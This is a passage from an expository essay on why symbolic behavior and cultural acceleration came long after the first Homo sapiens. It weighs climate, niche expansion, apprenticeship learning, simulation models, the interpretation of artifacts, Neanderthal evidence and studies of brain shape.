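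### Innovations and climate in southern Africa

Southern Africa allows a more direct test, because researchers can compare the dates of innovations with local climate records. In *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change*, Ziegler, Simon and colleagues (2013) found that the main bursts of innovation in South Africa came when the region was rapidly becoming wetter. During these periods, the Northern Hemisphere was turning very cold and droughts were widespread in the northern part of sub-Saharan Africa. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the contrast to changes in Atlantic circulation.

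The result fits both suggestions about the first delay, because the South African climate was both changing quickly and improving. But the result depends heavily on the disputed dates of the Still Bay and Howiesons Poort. If the dates that give them longer durations are right, a match with short wet periods is less convincing.

*Climate, Environment and Early Human Innovation* reduces this problem by taking its climate evidence from the same layers as the artifacts. The researchers analyzed carbon and oxygen in ostrich eggshell, along with animal bones and shellfish, from Blombos (98 to 73 ka) and Klipdrift Shelter (72 to 59 ka). Vegetation, dryness, the season of rainfall and sea temperature all changed while people were using the sites. These changes clearly affected how people got their food, but the results are evidence against a direct link between the changes and the cultural innovations.

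This is the better test of whether local conditions prompted people to innovate, but it covers only two sites, and people there may have learned some techniques from groups elsewhere. Climate could still have mattered across the wider region by changing how many people lived there or how often they met.

### A wider range of habitats

Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, studied all of Africa to find out whether people spread because more of the continent became suitable for them or because they learned to live in more kinds of places.

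The researchers collected 479 dated layers from African sites between 120 and 14 ka and used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and vegetation at each place and time. They then compared two statistical models, one in which people lived in the same range of conditions throughout and one in which the range could change. Because younger sites are more common, they drew 100 samples with the sites spread evenly over time. The model with a changing range was clearly better in 91 of them.

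From about 70 ka, people increasingly used forests in West and Central Africa and deserts in the north. The model with a fixed range did not reproduce this, so climate change alone does not explain it. A different climate simulation gave similar results.

These findings count against the simplest climate explanation, in which people were waiting for better conditions. According to the Max Planck Society's *Before dispersing out of Africa, humans learned to thrive in diverse habitats*, the easiest route out of Africa was harder to use at 70 to 50 ka than it had been earlier. Yet the dispersal in that period succeeded, while the earlier ones left no detectable ancestry in living people outside Africa.

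The results fit better with the idea that people had become good at dealing with varied and changing conditions, but Hallett and colleagues did not test what caused this. Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2025) that the likely explanation was "a more connected species", in which ideas moved between groups more easily. The study also does not show that the population had grown, since deserts support few people. The sampling corrected for the smaller number of older sites overall, but it may not have corrected for older sites being especially hard to find in forests.

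The change also came after people had begun making shell beads in Morocco, and at about the time others were engraving ochre at Blombos. The move into new habitats may therefore have resulted from cultural changes that had already begun.

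## The view that culture needed time to build

If culture was already changing before people moved into forests and deserts, we still have to explain why it changed so slowly. One answer is that people had to invent tools, practices and institutions in a certain order. On this view, many of the abilities we think of as part of a modern mind develop only in people who grow up among these inventions, so early *Homo sapiens* could have had brains like ours without thinking in many of the ways we do.

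Writing, for example, is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a special ability to read, and a child who never encounters writing never learns to read. Yet practiced readers cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Kim Sterelny argues that people cope well with writing, markets and formal institutions because they learn new skills, not because they inherit ready-made solutions to Stone Age problems. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* extends this approach to mathematics and to understanding what other people think.

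In a reply to Sterelny's essay, Catherine Driscoll argued that inherited solutions may be more flexible than he allows. We still need to recognize faces, for example, and someone equipped to handle the roles and rules of a small Stone Age community might also manage those of a university. The example of reading shows that culture can add a mental skill, but not how much of modern thought it has added.

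### Renfrew's weights and property

Renfrew's own solution to the paradox relies on what the philosopher John Searle called "institutional facts", which hold only because a community accepts them. A coin, for example, has value because people agree that it does. Property and marriage are also institutional facts, and Renfrew adds the high value of gold and shared religious beliefs. He wants archaeologists to find out when each first appeared in each region.

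He thinks many of them began with the handling of physical objects. His example is a set of stone cubes that people of the Indus Valley civilization used as weights nearly 4,000 years ago. He suggests that the idea of weight came from holding one object in each hand and feeling that they balanced. People could then choose a stone as a standard, compare other things with it, and notice that two such stones balanced something twice as heavy. With a shared set of weights, they could agree on how much of one good to exchange for another. Coins, which first appeared in the Aegean in the sixth century BC, combined this kind of measurement with metalworking and the agreement that certain metals were valuable.

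Settled life made such ideas more useful. A family that has sown a field, built a house or raised a herd has a reason to keep others from taking it. A family with a house can also store grain and hides, and has to decide who will inherit them. According to Renfrew, many hunter-gatherer societies had no concept of property that a person could give away or leave to an heir. He thinks that in western Asia this concept came with villages and farming.

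The same villages contained small figures, some of which may represent gods. But Renfrew dates the first buildings recognizable as shrines, and the first nearly life-sized human images, to a few centuries before farming began in western Asia. People may have developed these forms of worship because they were staying longer in one place, but not because they had become farmers.

Renfrew at first thought that this sequence of property, measurement and exchange might apply widely, but he later decided that it was one path among several. In Mesoamerica, for instance, people developed calendars more precise than any in Europe or China before the telescope. This revision makes his account more plausible but harder to test, because if the same ideas appeared in a different order in some region, he can call that another path.

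The account explains what followed settlement better than it explains why people settled when they did. To explain that timing, it must be combined with another cause, such as climate. It also does not explain the first delay, since people were making beads and engravings tens of thousands of years before they lived in villages.

### Donald and memory outside the head

In *The sapient paradox*, Merlin Donald suggests there may be no paradox if the climate ruled out earlier farming, or if Ice Age boats and paintings count as part of the rapid change. In the second case, useful ways of thinking could have accumulated until they reached a tipping point. But he still wants an explanation for the recent acceleration, and he sees no evidence of a major change in the brain that could have caused it.

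Donald looks for the cause in the technology of symbols. People can remember only so much, and what they don't pass on is lost when they die. A written record can outlast its author, and other people can check it, correct it and compare it with other records. Donald calls this "external symbolic storage", and it lets people build on longer and more complicated chains of thought than anyone could keep in mind.

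However, writing came too late to start the acceleration. Renfrew dates its appearance in Mesopotamia to soon after the first cities, which developed not long after 4000 BC, when farming there was already several thousand years old. He therefore argued that people without writing also stored ideas in objects. This is plausible, but if objects such as engraved ochre count as storage, people had external memory by at least 75 ka, so external memory alone cannot explain why change sped up at 10 ka. Donald would need to show that a more powerful kind of storage appeared at about that time.

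Donald also discusses Edwin Hutchins's argument that a network of people, objects and customs can make its members seem more capable than they are. For example, someone who adds two large numbers by rote can get the right answer without understanding why the method works. If Hutchins is right, we should be careful about inferring a new kind of brain from a new kind of behavior, because a person with an ordinary brain could do something new after joining a group with a good method.

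### How children learn difficult skills

Sterelny's account in *From hominins to humans* deals mainly with the first delay. He argues that people became behaviorally modern when they could pass on knowledge accurately enough for improvements to survive and accumulate. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's 2016 summary of the paper, also titled *From hominins to humans*, quotes him as saying that modernity probably also required faster innovation.

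Sterelny's model for this kind of learning is apprenticeship. An expert divides a difficult job into smaller tasks and gives the learner one that is challenging but manageable. Each task prepares the learner for the next. The learner works among tools, half-finished objects and other people's mistakes, and can ask for advice. He calls this "hybrid learning", because learners experiment for themselves in surroundings that other people have arranged.

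This can make a large difference to a skill with many steps. Suppose a learner has to master all 14 steps of making the Tierra del Fuego arrows. If the chance of learning each step correctly is 95 percent, and the steps are independent, the chance of learning them all is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 percent. If better practice raises the chance for each step to 99 percent, the chance of learning them all rises to about 87 percent.

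Apprenticeship could have begun without deliberate teaching. If adults regularly made stone tools in camp, children would have found flakes and broken cores to play with. Children who learned more from these scraps would have become better foragers, and better foragers could feed their own children for longer while the children learned. Sterelny thinks this feedback gradually improved both teaching and people's ability to learn.

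In *Farewell to Behavioural Modernity?*, Sterelny and Hiscock (2025) describe how children learn in recent forager societies. Toddlers learn mostly from their parents, especially their mothers. From about 4 to 12, children spend much of the day in groups of mixed ages, playing with small tools made for them or with adults' equipment. They have little supervision, but they see adults work and sometimes join in. Adolescents learn the hardest skills from older people, often close relatives. Formal teaching is mostly for these skills, social rules and specialized knowledge.

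This system depends on several conditions that probably took a long time to develop. Adults have to be patient with children who interrupt them and borrow their tools, and they have to find enough food to support many years of learning. Predators must have learned to avoid camps for children to play safely unsupervised. Learning from other groups requires peaceful contact, which recent foragers maintain through customs of kinship, exchange and ritual, many of which people also had to develop.

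New skills are especially easy to lose. If only two or three people can make a tool that is hard to replace, children rarely see it made and are unlikely to be allowed to play with it. A few deaths or departures can end the practice, particularly in a small, isolated group. A group short of food also cannot risk much experimentation. Hunters who switch from spears to bows, for example, may do worse until they have a powerful bow, suitable arrows and enough practice. People can therefore lack a better tool even when they are capable of inventing it.

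Sterelny and Hiscock also point out that one technique can make many others possible. People who can make string can go on to make nets, snares, fitted clothing, rafts and bows. Glue that holds a stone point on a spear can hold small blades in other tools. Such discoveries would have sped up innovation without any change in the brain. The process may have been incomplete even at the end of the Ice Age, since the evidence for large fish traps, long game-drive lines and boats that took hundreds of days of skilled work all comes from the Holocene.

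Sterelny and Hiscock argue that social and economic changes could have been enough, but they do not rule out biological change. They think tolerance and impulse control probably evolved through an interaction between genes and culture, and that people became better at combining information from different sources. A late change in the brain could therefore have helped bring about the kind of childhood they describe.

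### Skills that require earlier skills

In *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, Madsen and Lipo (2014) simulate what happens when people have to learn skills in order. They arrange the skills in trees with the most basic skill at the top, and nobody can learn a skill without knowing those above it on the same branch.

In one version, each skill leads to three others, with three levels below the first, so a tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 skills. The simulated people begin with a few skills, mostly basic ones. They learn from others who are already culturally similar to them, and sometimes discover skills alone. If a learner tries to copy a skill without knowing the ones that lead to it, the attempt fails, but the other person may teach one of the missing skills instead.

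This chance affects how long learning takes. Suppose a learner who knows nothing in a tree repeatedly meets an expert in one of its lowest skills, which requires three earlier skills. If the expert teaches a missing earlier skill in 10 percent of meetings, the learner needs 31 meetings on average to learn all four skills. If the chance is 90 percent, the average is just over four. Few people would reach the lowest levels in the first case, even with plenty of experts around.

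Madsen and Lipo found that frequent teaching of missing skills, combined with individual learning and innovation, led to richer collections of skills. Their "teaching" includes working beside an experienced person who offers guidance, so the result is compatible with Sterelny and Hiscock's finding that foragers do little formal teaching. Because the model's trees of skills stay the same size throughout, it shows how people might come to learn more of the available skills but not how they create new possibilities.

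### A model in which problems change too

In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2025) built a model in which a society's technology and its problems change together, to find out when technology would keep becoming more complex without a fixed limit.

Two strings of zeros and ones represent the society. The first, T, stands for its tools, skills and knowledge, and the second, S, for its needs, problems and goals. A longer string is more complex. Either string can grow, because people can take up new goals as well as invent new tools.

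The closer the two strings match, the better the technology suits the society's problems. Winters and Charbonneau measure this fit, E, as follows:

E = 1 − D / max(C_T, C_S)

C_T and C_S are the lengths of the two strings. D is the smallest number of digits that someone would have to add, remove or change to turn one string into the other. A perfect match gives E = 1. The society's resources, R, depend on both the fit and the lengths:

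R = C_S × E − C_T × (1 − E)

The first term is the resources gained by solving problems, and the second is the resources used to maintain technology that does not suit them. For example, if T is 1011 and S is 1001, changing one digit makes them match, so E is 0.75. The resources are 4 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 2. Two strings of 100 digits with the same E would give 50. If the strings are equally long, the society loses resources whenever E is below one half, and longer strings increase the loss.

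Resources determine how many changes the society can try in each generation. Each change adds, removes or flips one random digit in either T or S, with equal probability. The society always accepts a change that improves the fit. It accepts other changes to its technology with probability 1 − η, and other changes to its problems with probability 1 − λ. If η is 0.8, it accepts one in five useless or harmful changes to its technology.

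Every society starts with two digits in each string and a reserve of 100 resource units. A run stops after 10,000 generations, when the technology reaches 10,000 digits, or when the society has used up its reserve and can no longer meet its resource needs. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of η and λ. About 98 percent of runs ended because resources ran out.

| η (technology) | λ (problems) | Result |
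|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | every society ran out of resources |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | longest average survival, about 3,060 generations, but technology usually stayed simple |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | most likely to last 10,000 generations, but only about 11.4 percent did |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | growth, where it occurred, began early and accelerated |

When societies accepted nearly every change, their technology matched their problems less and less. Many societies that accepted almost nothing but improvements settled into a close match between a few tools and a few problems, with strings averaging only about 11 digits. They managed well enough but had little reason to change. Lasting growth required enough random change to disturb this match and enough selection to restore it.

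Building culture also required resources. If a technology is represented as a string of binary digits, there are more ways to add a digit than to remove or flip one, so additions offer more chances of improvement. A poor society can try few changes and may never find a useful addition, but each success provides resources to try more. Technology could therefore stay simple for a long time and then grow quickly.

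The model makes a long period of simple technology seem less strange, but the 98 percent figure includes many settings in which failure was almost certain, so it does not estimate how often real societies failed. The simulated societies also have no neighbors who could help them recover a lost skill. Africa's many separate populations make a long wait harder to explain, as they do for the idea of two stable states. If each society has an 11.4 percent chance of lasting 10,000 generations, the chance that at least one of six independent societies will last that long is slightly better than even.

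Nobody knows what values of η and λ would describe people at 200 ka. Winters and Charbonneau think the most plausible path is a gradual increase in both. Better teaching might have caused such an increase by helping people recognize and keep useful changes. But as with Henrich's equation, better brains might also have caused the increase.

### Acceleration at almost any date

This view's main advantage is that it can explain a slow start and a later acceleration with the same process. Richerson and colleagues suggest that culture can sometimes grow "hyper-exponentially", meaning that its growth rate increases as it grows. A simple equation for this is:

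dx/dt = kx²

Here x is the amount of culture and k is a constant. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first took 128,000 years, the next four would take 64,000, 32,000, 16,000 and 8,000 years. After 248,000 years, culture would have doubled only five times. It would double another five times in the next 7,750 years, even though people's brains had not changed.

But changing the first doubling time gives a very different history. If the first doubling took 60,000 years, growth would become extremely fast about 120,000 years after the start. If cities had appeared 180,000 years ago, the equation could have explained them just as well. Until someone estimates the early growth rate from independent evidence, the theory describes the shape of the change but does not predict its date.

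The equation also leaves out losses like those in southern Africa, where new innovations took 15,000 to 20,000 years to replace the old ones, according to *Language and other artifacts*. The paper suggests that people may not have been able to reliably preserve and build on innovations until quite late. That fits Sterelny's account, but the account can fit any record if researchers explain every gain by good learning conditions and every loss by bad ones.

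Sterelny acknowledged that his model could be tested "only in coarse, preliminary ways". In *The Evolved Apprentice Model*, a later reply to critics, he also worried that applying it to the way people share knowledge today might make it too general to explain much. Sterelny and Hiscock have since put more weight on early cultural accumulation, because Sterelny's earlier paper underestimated the richness of the first part of the Middle Stone Age. This change is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it also shows how easily the view can fit different dates.

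The order of inventions offers a better test. If one practice depends on another, the two should appear in the same order in regions that had no contact, whatever the dates. For example, it would count against Renfrew's account of western Asia if heritable property commonly appeared elsewhere before any form of settled life. Finding string before nets would do little to distinguish the theories, because they all predict it.

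Researchers could also look for places where the supposed requirements were present but culture did not accumulate. Suppose archaeologists found that well-fed, well-connected groups were common 250,000 years ago, and that beginners' spoiled cores lay beside expert work, as we would expect if children practiced near skilled adults. If these groups' skills still did not build up for another 150,000 years, missing social conditions would be a poor explanation for the delay, and a limit in the brain would become more likely. A biological cause would also be more likely if new skills appeared suddenly in many regions, soon after a genetic change and with no earlier signs of them.

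*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* reports that cultural practices and ways of passing them on became more complex together over the past 3.3 million years, as Sterelny's view predicts. However, the evidence is strongest where researchers can identify teaching without inferring it from how difficult an object was to make. If they assume that complicated tools required complicated teaching, that assumption alone will make the two appear to increase together.

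Neanderthals provide another test. Sterelny and Hiscock expect Neanderthal culture to have built up in the same way but to a lesser degree, because Neanderthal groups seem to have been smaller and less connected, and some evidence suggests that their children were short of food. If researchers found that isolated, hungry Neanderthal groups had maintained complex and growing traditions for many thousands of years, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

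## What artifacts can show about ancient minds

The explanations so far concern the same objects but differ on what their dates show. Klein takes the spread of ornaments after 50 ka as a sign that the minds that produced them were new. If small populations or slow learning caused the delay, the same ornaments show only when a practice became common among people who could have taken it up much earlier. Sterelny (2017) writes in *Artifacts, Symbols, Thoughts* that, until fairly recently, researchers often supposed that changes in the material record followed advances in thinking fairly directly.

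The ability to make a bead must be at least as old as the bead, but it could be far older. A researcher who says the ability was new is relying on the fact that nobody has found older beads. We therefore need to know what an object shows about its maker, and also what we can infer about people who left no objects.

### From object to mind

When archaeologists find a shell with a hole in it in a Middle Stone Age cave, they first have to work out what, if anything, people did with it. Waves and predatory snails also make holes in shells, so researchers look for wear around the hole and pierce modern shells for comparison. Even when people clearly collected or altered an object, its use may be uncertain. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) notes that red ochre, which some researchers take as a sign of ritual, can also repel insects, help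 glue to set or serve as camouflage. Archaeologists often call an object an ornament because they can't see a practical use for it, which is a weak reason when they know so little about its owner's life.

Even if someone wore the shell, it may not have stood for anything. In *Symbolism Without Symbols*, Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi (2026) argue that inferring symbols from artifacts is unsound. They examine this inference using the ideas of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, whom archaeologists often cite to support it. Peirce sorted signs by how they refer to things. An icon resembles what it refers to, as a carved bull resembles a bull. An index has a physical or causal connection with what it refers to, as smoke has with fire. A symbol refers to something only because people have agreed that it does, as a dove refers to peace.

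For Peirce, a sign needs three parts: something that refers, something it refers to, and an interpretation that connects them. An archaeologist can dig up only the first. People at Blombos may have agreed that a shell bead meant membership of a certain family, but that agreement would have left nothing in the ground, so the archaeologist has to supply the other two parts. Kuipers and colleagues conclude that archaeologists often construct symbols themselves instead of reconstructing the ones ancient people used.

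Some researchers think many ornaments make more sense as indexes than as symbols. If the members of one group regularly wear eggshell beads when they meet, the beads will come to indicate membership without anyone deciding what they mean. Most jewelry today makes people more attractive or shows their status without standing for an idea. A wedding ring is a symbol, but we know this only because we know the custom.

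The usual tests for symbols are also too broad. Some archaeologists look for apparently arbitrary habits that vary from place to place, but animals have such habits too. In one group of wild chimpanzees, a female named Julie began putting a stalk of grass in her ear, and others copied her and continued after she died. Clans of sperm whales have their own patterns of calls, which seem to mark who belongs. Kuipers and colleagues object that researchers accept this kind of evidence from ancient humans but dismiss it in animals. *All that glitters is not gold* (2025), a commentary on Stibbard-Hawkes's article, uses the term "false symbols" for things that look special and seem symbolic but are not. Its main example is "primate art".

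This criticism is strong against claims about a single shell, but weaker where many objects follow the same pattern. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, yet archaeologists don't doubt that it is writing. The comparison is limited, as Kuipers and colleagues could point out, because Linear A resembles scripts we can read, while nothing connects the engraved eggshells from Diepkloof with any known system. But 270 fragments with the same few designs still suggest that people there shared rules for decorating eggshells, whatever the designs meant.

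The last step is to infer a mental capacity, often language, from symbols. The linguist Rudolf Botha examined the claim that the makers of the Blombos beads must have had fully grammatical language. He argued that each step in such an argument needs a testable supporting theory that is backed by evidence and was not invented just for that argument. Stibbard-Hawkes cites research showing that children's understanding of symbols does not develop in parallel with their grammar, which gives some reason to doubt a link between beads and grammar.

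Coolidge, Overmann and Wynn (2024), in *On the problem of the interpretation of symbols and symbolism in archaeology*, call identifying prehistoric symbols "more art than science" and want to base it on theories of how the mind works. They warn against putting engraved ochre, incised bones and figurative art into one category, because making them requires different mental abilities. Researchers also tend to generalize from one maker to a whole species, even though a single engraving shows at most what one person could do.

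A bead can support more modest conclusions without any claim about symbols. Someone chose the shell, and anyone who wore several together needed string. Kuipers and colleagues want archaeologists to study how people made ornaments, where they got the materials and how the forms changed. This approach does not try to date the first symbolic mind, but it can show when a technique became common and how long it lasted. An explanation of the first delay mostly has to account for these facts.

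### What three groups of foragers would leave behind

The archaeologist Steven Mithen thought it "intuitively unlikely" that people would express themselves in perishable materials without also using bone and stone. If he is right, a layer with well-preserved bone but no art or ornaments probably belonged to people who made none. Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist who works with the Hadza, tested this assumption using almost complete records of the belongings of three African groups: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest and the G//ana of Botswana (the slashes stand for a click). Ethnographers made the records in the 20th century, when all three groups lived mainly by hunting and gathering. These people had myths, rituals, music and fully complex languages, so a test that classes them as less than modern must be wrong.

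The records list 256 artifacts. Stibbard-Hawkes judged whether the materials in each would normally survive in the ground. He counted stone, bone, metal, plastic, eggshell, horn and tortoise shell as durable, although the outer layers of horn and tortoise shell rot. He counted wood, bark, seeds, plant fiber, fur and fat as perishable. Bogs, deserts and frozen ground can preserve these, but such conditions are rare. He treated an artifact as possible evidence of symbolism if people decorated it, wore it as an ornament, made music with it, played with it, or had no practical use for it. When in doubt, he chose the option that made the groups more visible to an archaeologist.

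Stone Age people had no iron or glass beads, so he made separate estimates for artifacts that contained traded materials. Those artifacts had an 82 percent chance of including a durable part. The table gives his estimates for artifacts without traded materials.

| Group | Artifacts recorded, including traded ones | Chance that an untraded artifact has a durable part | Same, for symbolic artifacts | Durable symbolic artifacts |
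|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 97 | 8% | 6% | a ritual horn |
| Hadza | 90 | 17% | 13% | bone beads, ostrich eggshell beads |
| G//ana | 69 | 24% | 34% | an eggshell headband, waistband and necklace; a dancing rattle |

Only seven untraded symbolic artifacts would leave anything durable. One is the rattle, whose pieces of eggshell would hardly look like human work. Five are beads or strings of beads, and the last is the Mbuti horn. A Mbuti settlement usually has just one horn, which is often made of wood instead of ivory or antelope horn and has little decoration.

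A future archaeologist would therefore probably find no sign that the Mbuti had art, music or ritual. Their decorated bark cloth would rot, and the unfired clay dolls of Hadza children would not last either. Ethnographers have not recorded rock painting in any of the three groups, and none of the groups carves figures from bone. The Hadza and Mbuti sometimes leave a dead person in a hut and pull it down over the body. The Hadza may also use a shallow hole or natural hollow. These burials have few grave goods and no markers, so an archaeologist might not recognize them as burials.

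The archaeologist would also get the order of inventions wrong. In all three groups, tools for preparing food and for making other tools are the most likely to have durable parts, apart from the eggshell ornaments of the G//ana. Clothing made without traded materials has only a 1 or 2 percent chance of having durable parts. Hammers and grindstones would therefore seem much older than clothes, even if people had invented them at the same time. The Hadza have also made beads from twigs, tubers and acacia pods. If a group that used only such materials switched to ostrich eggshell, beads would look like a new invention, and the archaeologist could easily mistake the change in material for a change in how people thought.

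Stibbard-Hawkes says that some tests would miss all three groups, but that is true only if archaeologists disregard beads. Klein accepts carefully made eggshell beads as evidence, so the G//ana would pass his test, the Hadza would pass in periods when they used eggshell, and only the Mbuti would clearly fail. The study also counts types of artifact, not how many of each type people made. One necklace contains many beads, and an archaeologist needs to find only a few. The Mbuti are enough to disprove the rule that modern people always leave durable symbols, but three groups are too few to show how often the rule fails.

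### What missing evidence can show

The records used by Stibbard-Hawkes cover at most 80 years, while the first delay lasted far longer and involved a whole continent. He raises this problem himself, noting that even if modern people do not always make durable ornaments, they might reinvent them often enough that some group would eventually leave some behind. He replies that nobody has shown this, and he points to Australia and the islands to its northwest, where early symbolic objects are scarce compared with those of Europe even though people have lived there for at least 50,000 years. The comparison supports his case, but perhaps less than it once did, because archaeologists have been finding more evidence there of ochre use, shells carried over long distances and possibly ancient art.

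The strongest challenge in the published commentaries is Sterelny's argument that we can sometimes learn a good deal from missing evidence. His example is the lack of evidence that *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, attached stone heads to handles. Because such tools are useful and their stone parts survive, Sterelny infers that these people did not regularly make them and, more boldly, that they were not capable of it.

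In his reply, Stibbard-Hawkes largely accepts the reasoning behind the first conclusion, though he notes possible African examples from about 500 ka. He rejects the second conclusion. He says an object's absence counts against a capacity only if people who made the object would probably have used enough durable material to leave a trace, and people who could make it would probably have done so. Tools with handles meet the first condition but may not meet the second, because someone has to discover both that a stone can be attached to a stick and why this is worth doing. One review of the ethnographic record found five cases in which people had lost the ability to make fire and not reinvented it, even though two dry sticks and some tinder are enough.

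A calculation shows how much the second condition matters. Suppose we initially think a population is equally likely to have had or lacked a capacity, and archaeologists then dig 20 well-preserved sites. If the people had the capacity and used it, each site has a 10 percent chance of containing evidence, so the chance of finding nothing at all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If everyone with the capacity used it, 20 empty sites would lower the probability that these people had it from 50 percent to about 11 percent.

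Now suppose that a population with the capacity had only an even chance of taking up the practice. If they had the capacity, the chance of finding nothing becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56. If they lacked it, the chance is 1. The probability that they had the capacity falls only to 0.56 / 1.56, or about 36 percent. No number of empty sites could bring it below a third, because a population with the capacity might never have taken up the practice.

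Several populations capable of making ornaments are less likely to have all gone without them than a single population is. If ten populations each had an even chance of taking up the practice, the chance that none did would be about one in a thousand. Many African groups lived before about 150 ka, so the lack of ornaments from that time should be taken seriously. But the calculation assumes that the populations were independent. If none of them had good string, or all were too small to keep a difficult craft, they would have lacked beads for the same reason. A long and widespread absence suggests that all these populations lacked something needed to make ornaments, but it could have been a technique or a social network rather than a mental ability.

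Stibbard-Hawkes also proposes that, when evidence is scarce, researchers start by assuming that all members of the genus *Homo* had comparable capacities. Researchers usually treat early humans as less capable until an object proves otherwise. The linguist Aritz Irurtzun objects that this change could lead to a dead end, because no artifact can prove that its makers lacked an ability.

Stibbard-Hawkes replies that he does not think the assumption is true, and he wants researchers to try to disprove it using anatomy and ancient DNA as well as artifacts. As a comparison, he cites a study he co-wrote, which found no clear evidence that going to school harmed distance vision among the Hadza. He still thinks it probably does, because the sample was small and there is good evidence from elsewhere. Similarly, a failure to prove that people at 300 ka were less capable than we are would not show that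 they were equally capable.

### Neanderthals and *Homo naledi*

Comparing modern humans with other human species is a test that relies less on missing evidence. If only people with modern skeletons had used pigments and ornaments, that would support a link between our anatomy and our culture, but if other species used them too, a modern skeleton was not necessary for this behavior.

Stibbard-Hawkes reports that Neanderthals were using ochre by 250 to 200 ka, not long after the earliest finds from Kenya and Zambia. They also made cord, and birch tar for glue. João Zilhão and his team found pigments and perforated seashells in Neanderthal layers in Spain. In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann, Zilhão and others dated such finds from one cave to about 115 ka. The earliest known *Homo sapiens* in Spain lived some 70,000 years later, so copying from them can hardly explain these finds, though Klein suspected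 it explained the ornaments from the Grotte du Renne.

Some of the other evidence is less secure. Hoffmann's team also dated hand stencils and other paintings in Spanish caves to more than 64.8 ka, which would make Neanderthals the painters, but Randall White and other specialists dispute this. Patrick Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2019 that making birch tar does not prove complex behavior. An engraved mussel shell from Java dates to about 540 to 440 ka and comes from a layer associated with *Homo erectus*, but nothing similar is known from around that time.

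The objections to treating objects as symbols apply to Neanderthal shells as much as to African ones. Anyone who accepts ochre and pierced shells as signs of a modern mind in Morocco should therefore accept them in Spain. If the Spanish finds prove little about the mind, so does much of the African evidence from before 100 ka.

*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa roughly 300,000 years ago and had a brain little more than a third the size of ours. In 2023 Lee Berger and his team claimed that members of the species had buried their dead deep inside the Rising Star cave system and engraved the walls. If they are right, neither practice requires a large brain, which would weaken the link between anatomy and behavior even more.

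María Martinón-Torres and colleagues argued that the team had not ruled out natural causes for the position of the bones or the marks on the walls. Kimberly Foecke, Alain Queffelec and Robyn Pickering re-examined the team's soil data and found no evidence that anyone had dug and refilled graves. The claims would support Stibbard-Hawkes's case against linking culture to anatomy, but for now they are too uncertain to support it much, and he warns that the data "may not be sound".

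The Neanderthal evidence is better, and Zilhão concludes from it that the capacity for symbolic behavior is older than the split between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists reason the same way about bodies when they infer that two closely related species with a shared feature probably inherited it from a common ancestor. The two lineages separated between about 700,000 and 400,000 years ago, so a capacity inherited from their common ancestor would be at least 400,000 years old.

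If Zilhão is right, both Klein and Tattersall are wrong, because the capacity is older than the modern skeleton. The delay would also be longer, lasting 258,000 years, or about 9,200 generations, from 400 ka to the Moroccan beads of 142 ka. It would no longer make sense to count from the first *Homo sapiens* fossils, and the cause of the delay would more likely be population, climate or the slow growth of culture.

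But Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* may not have inherited their shared abilities from a common ancestor. They started with similar brains and lived in similar ways, so they could have developed the same abilities separately. They also interbred, so useful genes could have passed between them after the split. Above all, the practices they clearly shared are fairly simple. Someone could color a shell and wear it without the larger working memory that Coolidge and Wynn propose, or the grammar that Berwick and Chomsky think only *Homo sapiens* had. The shells and pigments are good evidence that making and using them did not require a modern skeleton, but Neanderthals may still have thought differently from us in other ways.

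## Whether brains and genes changed after the first Homo sapiens

Skulls and DNA can show, independently of artifacts, whether people changed biologically during the first delay. If brains were still evolving long after the first *Homo sapiens*, some of the delay may have occurred because new abilities had not yet evolved. If the important changes were already complete, the cause must be population, climate or culture.

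### The shape of the brain

Brains rot, but the inside of a skull preserves their size and rough shape. Researchers scan a fossil skull and make a digital cast of the space inside, called an endocast. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) puts the brains from Jebel Irhoud at about 1,400 milliliters, within the range of living people. A later increase in brain size therefore does not explain the delay in modern behavior.

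The braincases from Jebel Irhoud differ from modern ones in shape, as they are long rather than round. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the positions of hundreds of matching points on endocasts. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), they used 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls and 89 skulls from present-day people. Younger fossils were closer to the modern shape, but only those less than 35,000 years old matched it. Since skulls from about 100 ka were not yet fully round, the team concluded that modern brain organization evolved between about 100 and 35 ka.

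Most of the change came from bulging of the parietal lobes and the cerebellum. The parietal lobes, toward the top and back of the brain, help with attention, planning and tool use. The cerebellum, underneath at the back, coordinates movement and also contributes to language and social understanding. Hublin thinks the rounding happened in parallel with the gradual appearance of modern behavior. If so, biology changed during the first delay, but slowly and not through a single mutation at 50 ka.

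Four skulls in the sample date to between 120 and 115 ka, and the next ones are no older than 36 ka. Because of this gap, the sample cannot show whether the rounding was steady or happened quickly, for example at 90 ka or 45 ka. A change at 90 ka would have come before the Blombos engravings, and one at 45 ka well after them.

The change may also have had a cause other than the brain. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022) tested this using children's skulls in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*. The brain almost stops growing at about age five or six, while the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. The skulls of early children should therefore already differ from those of children today if early brains had a different form, but only adult skulls should differ if growth of the face pushed the braincase out of shape.

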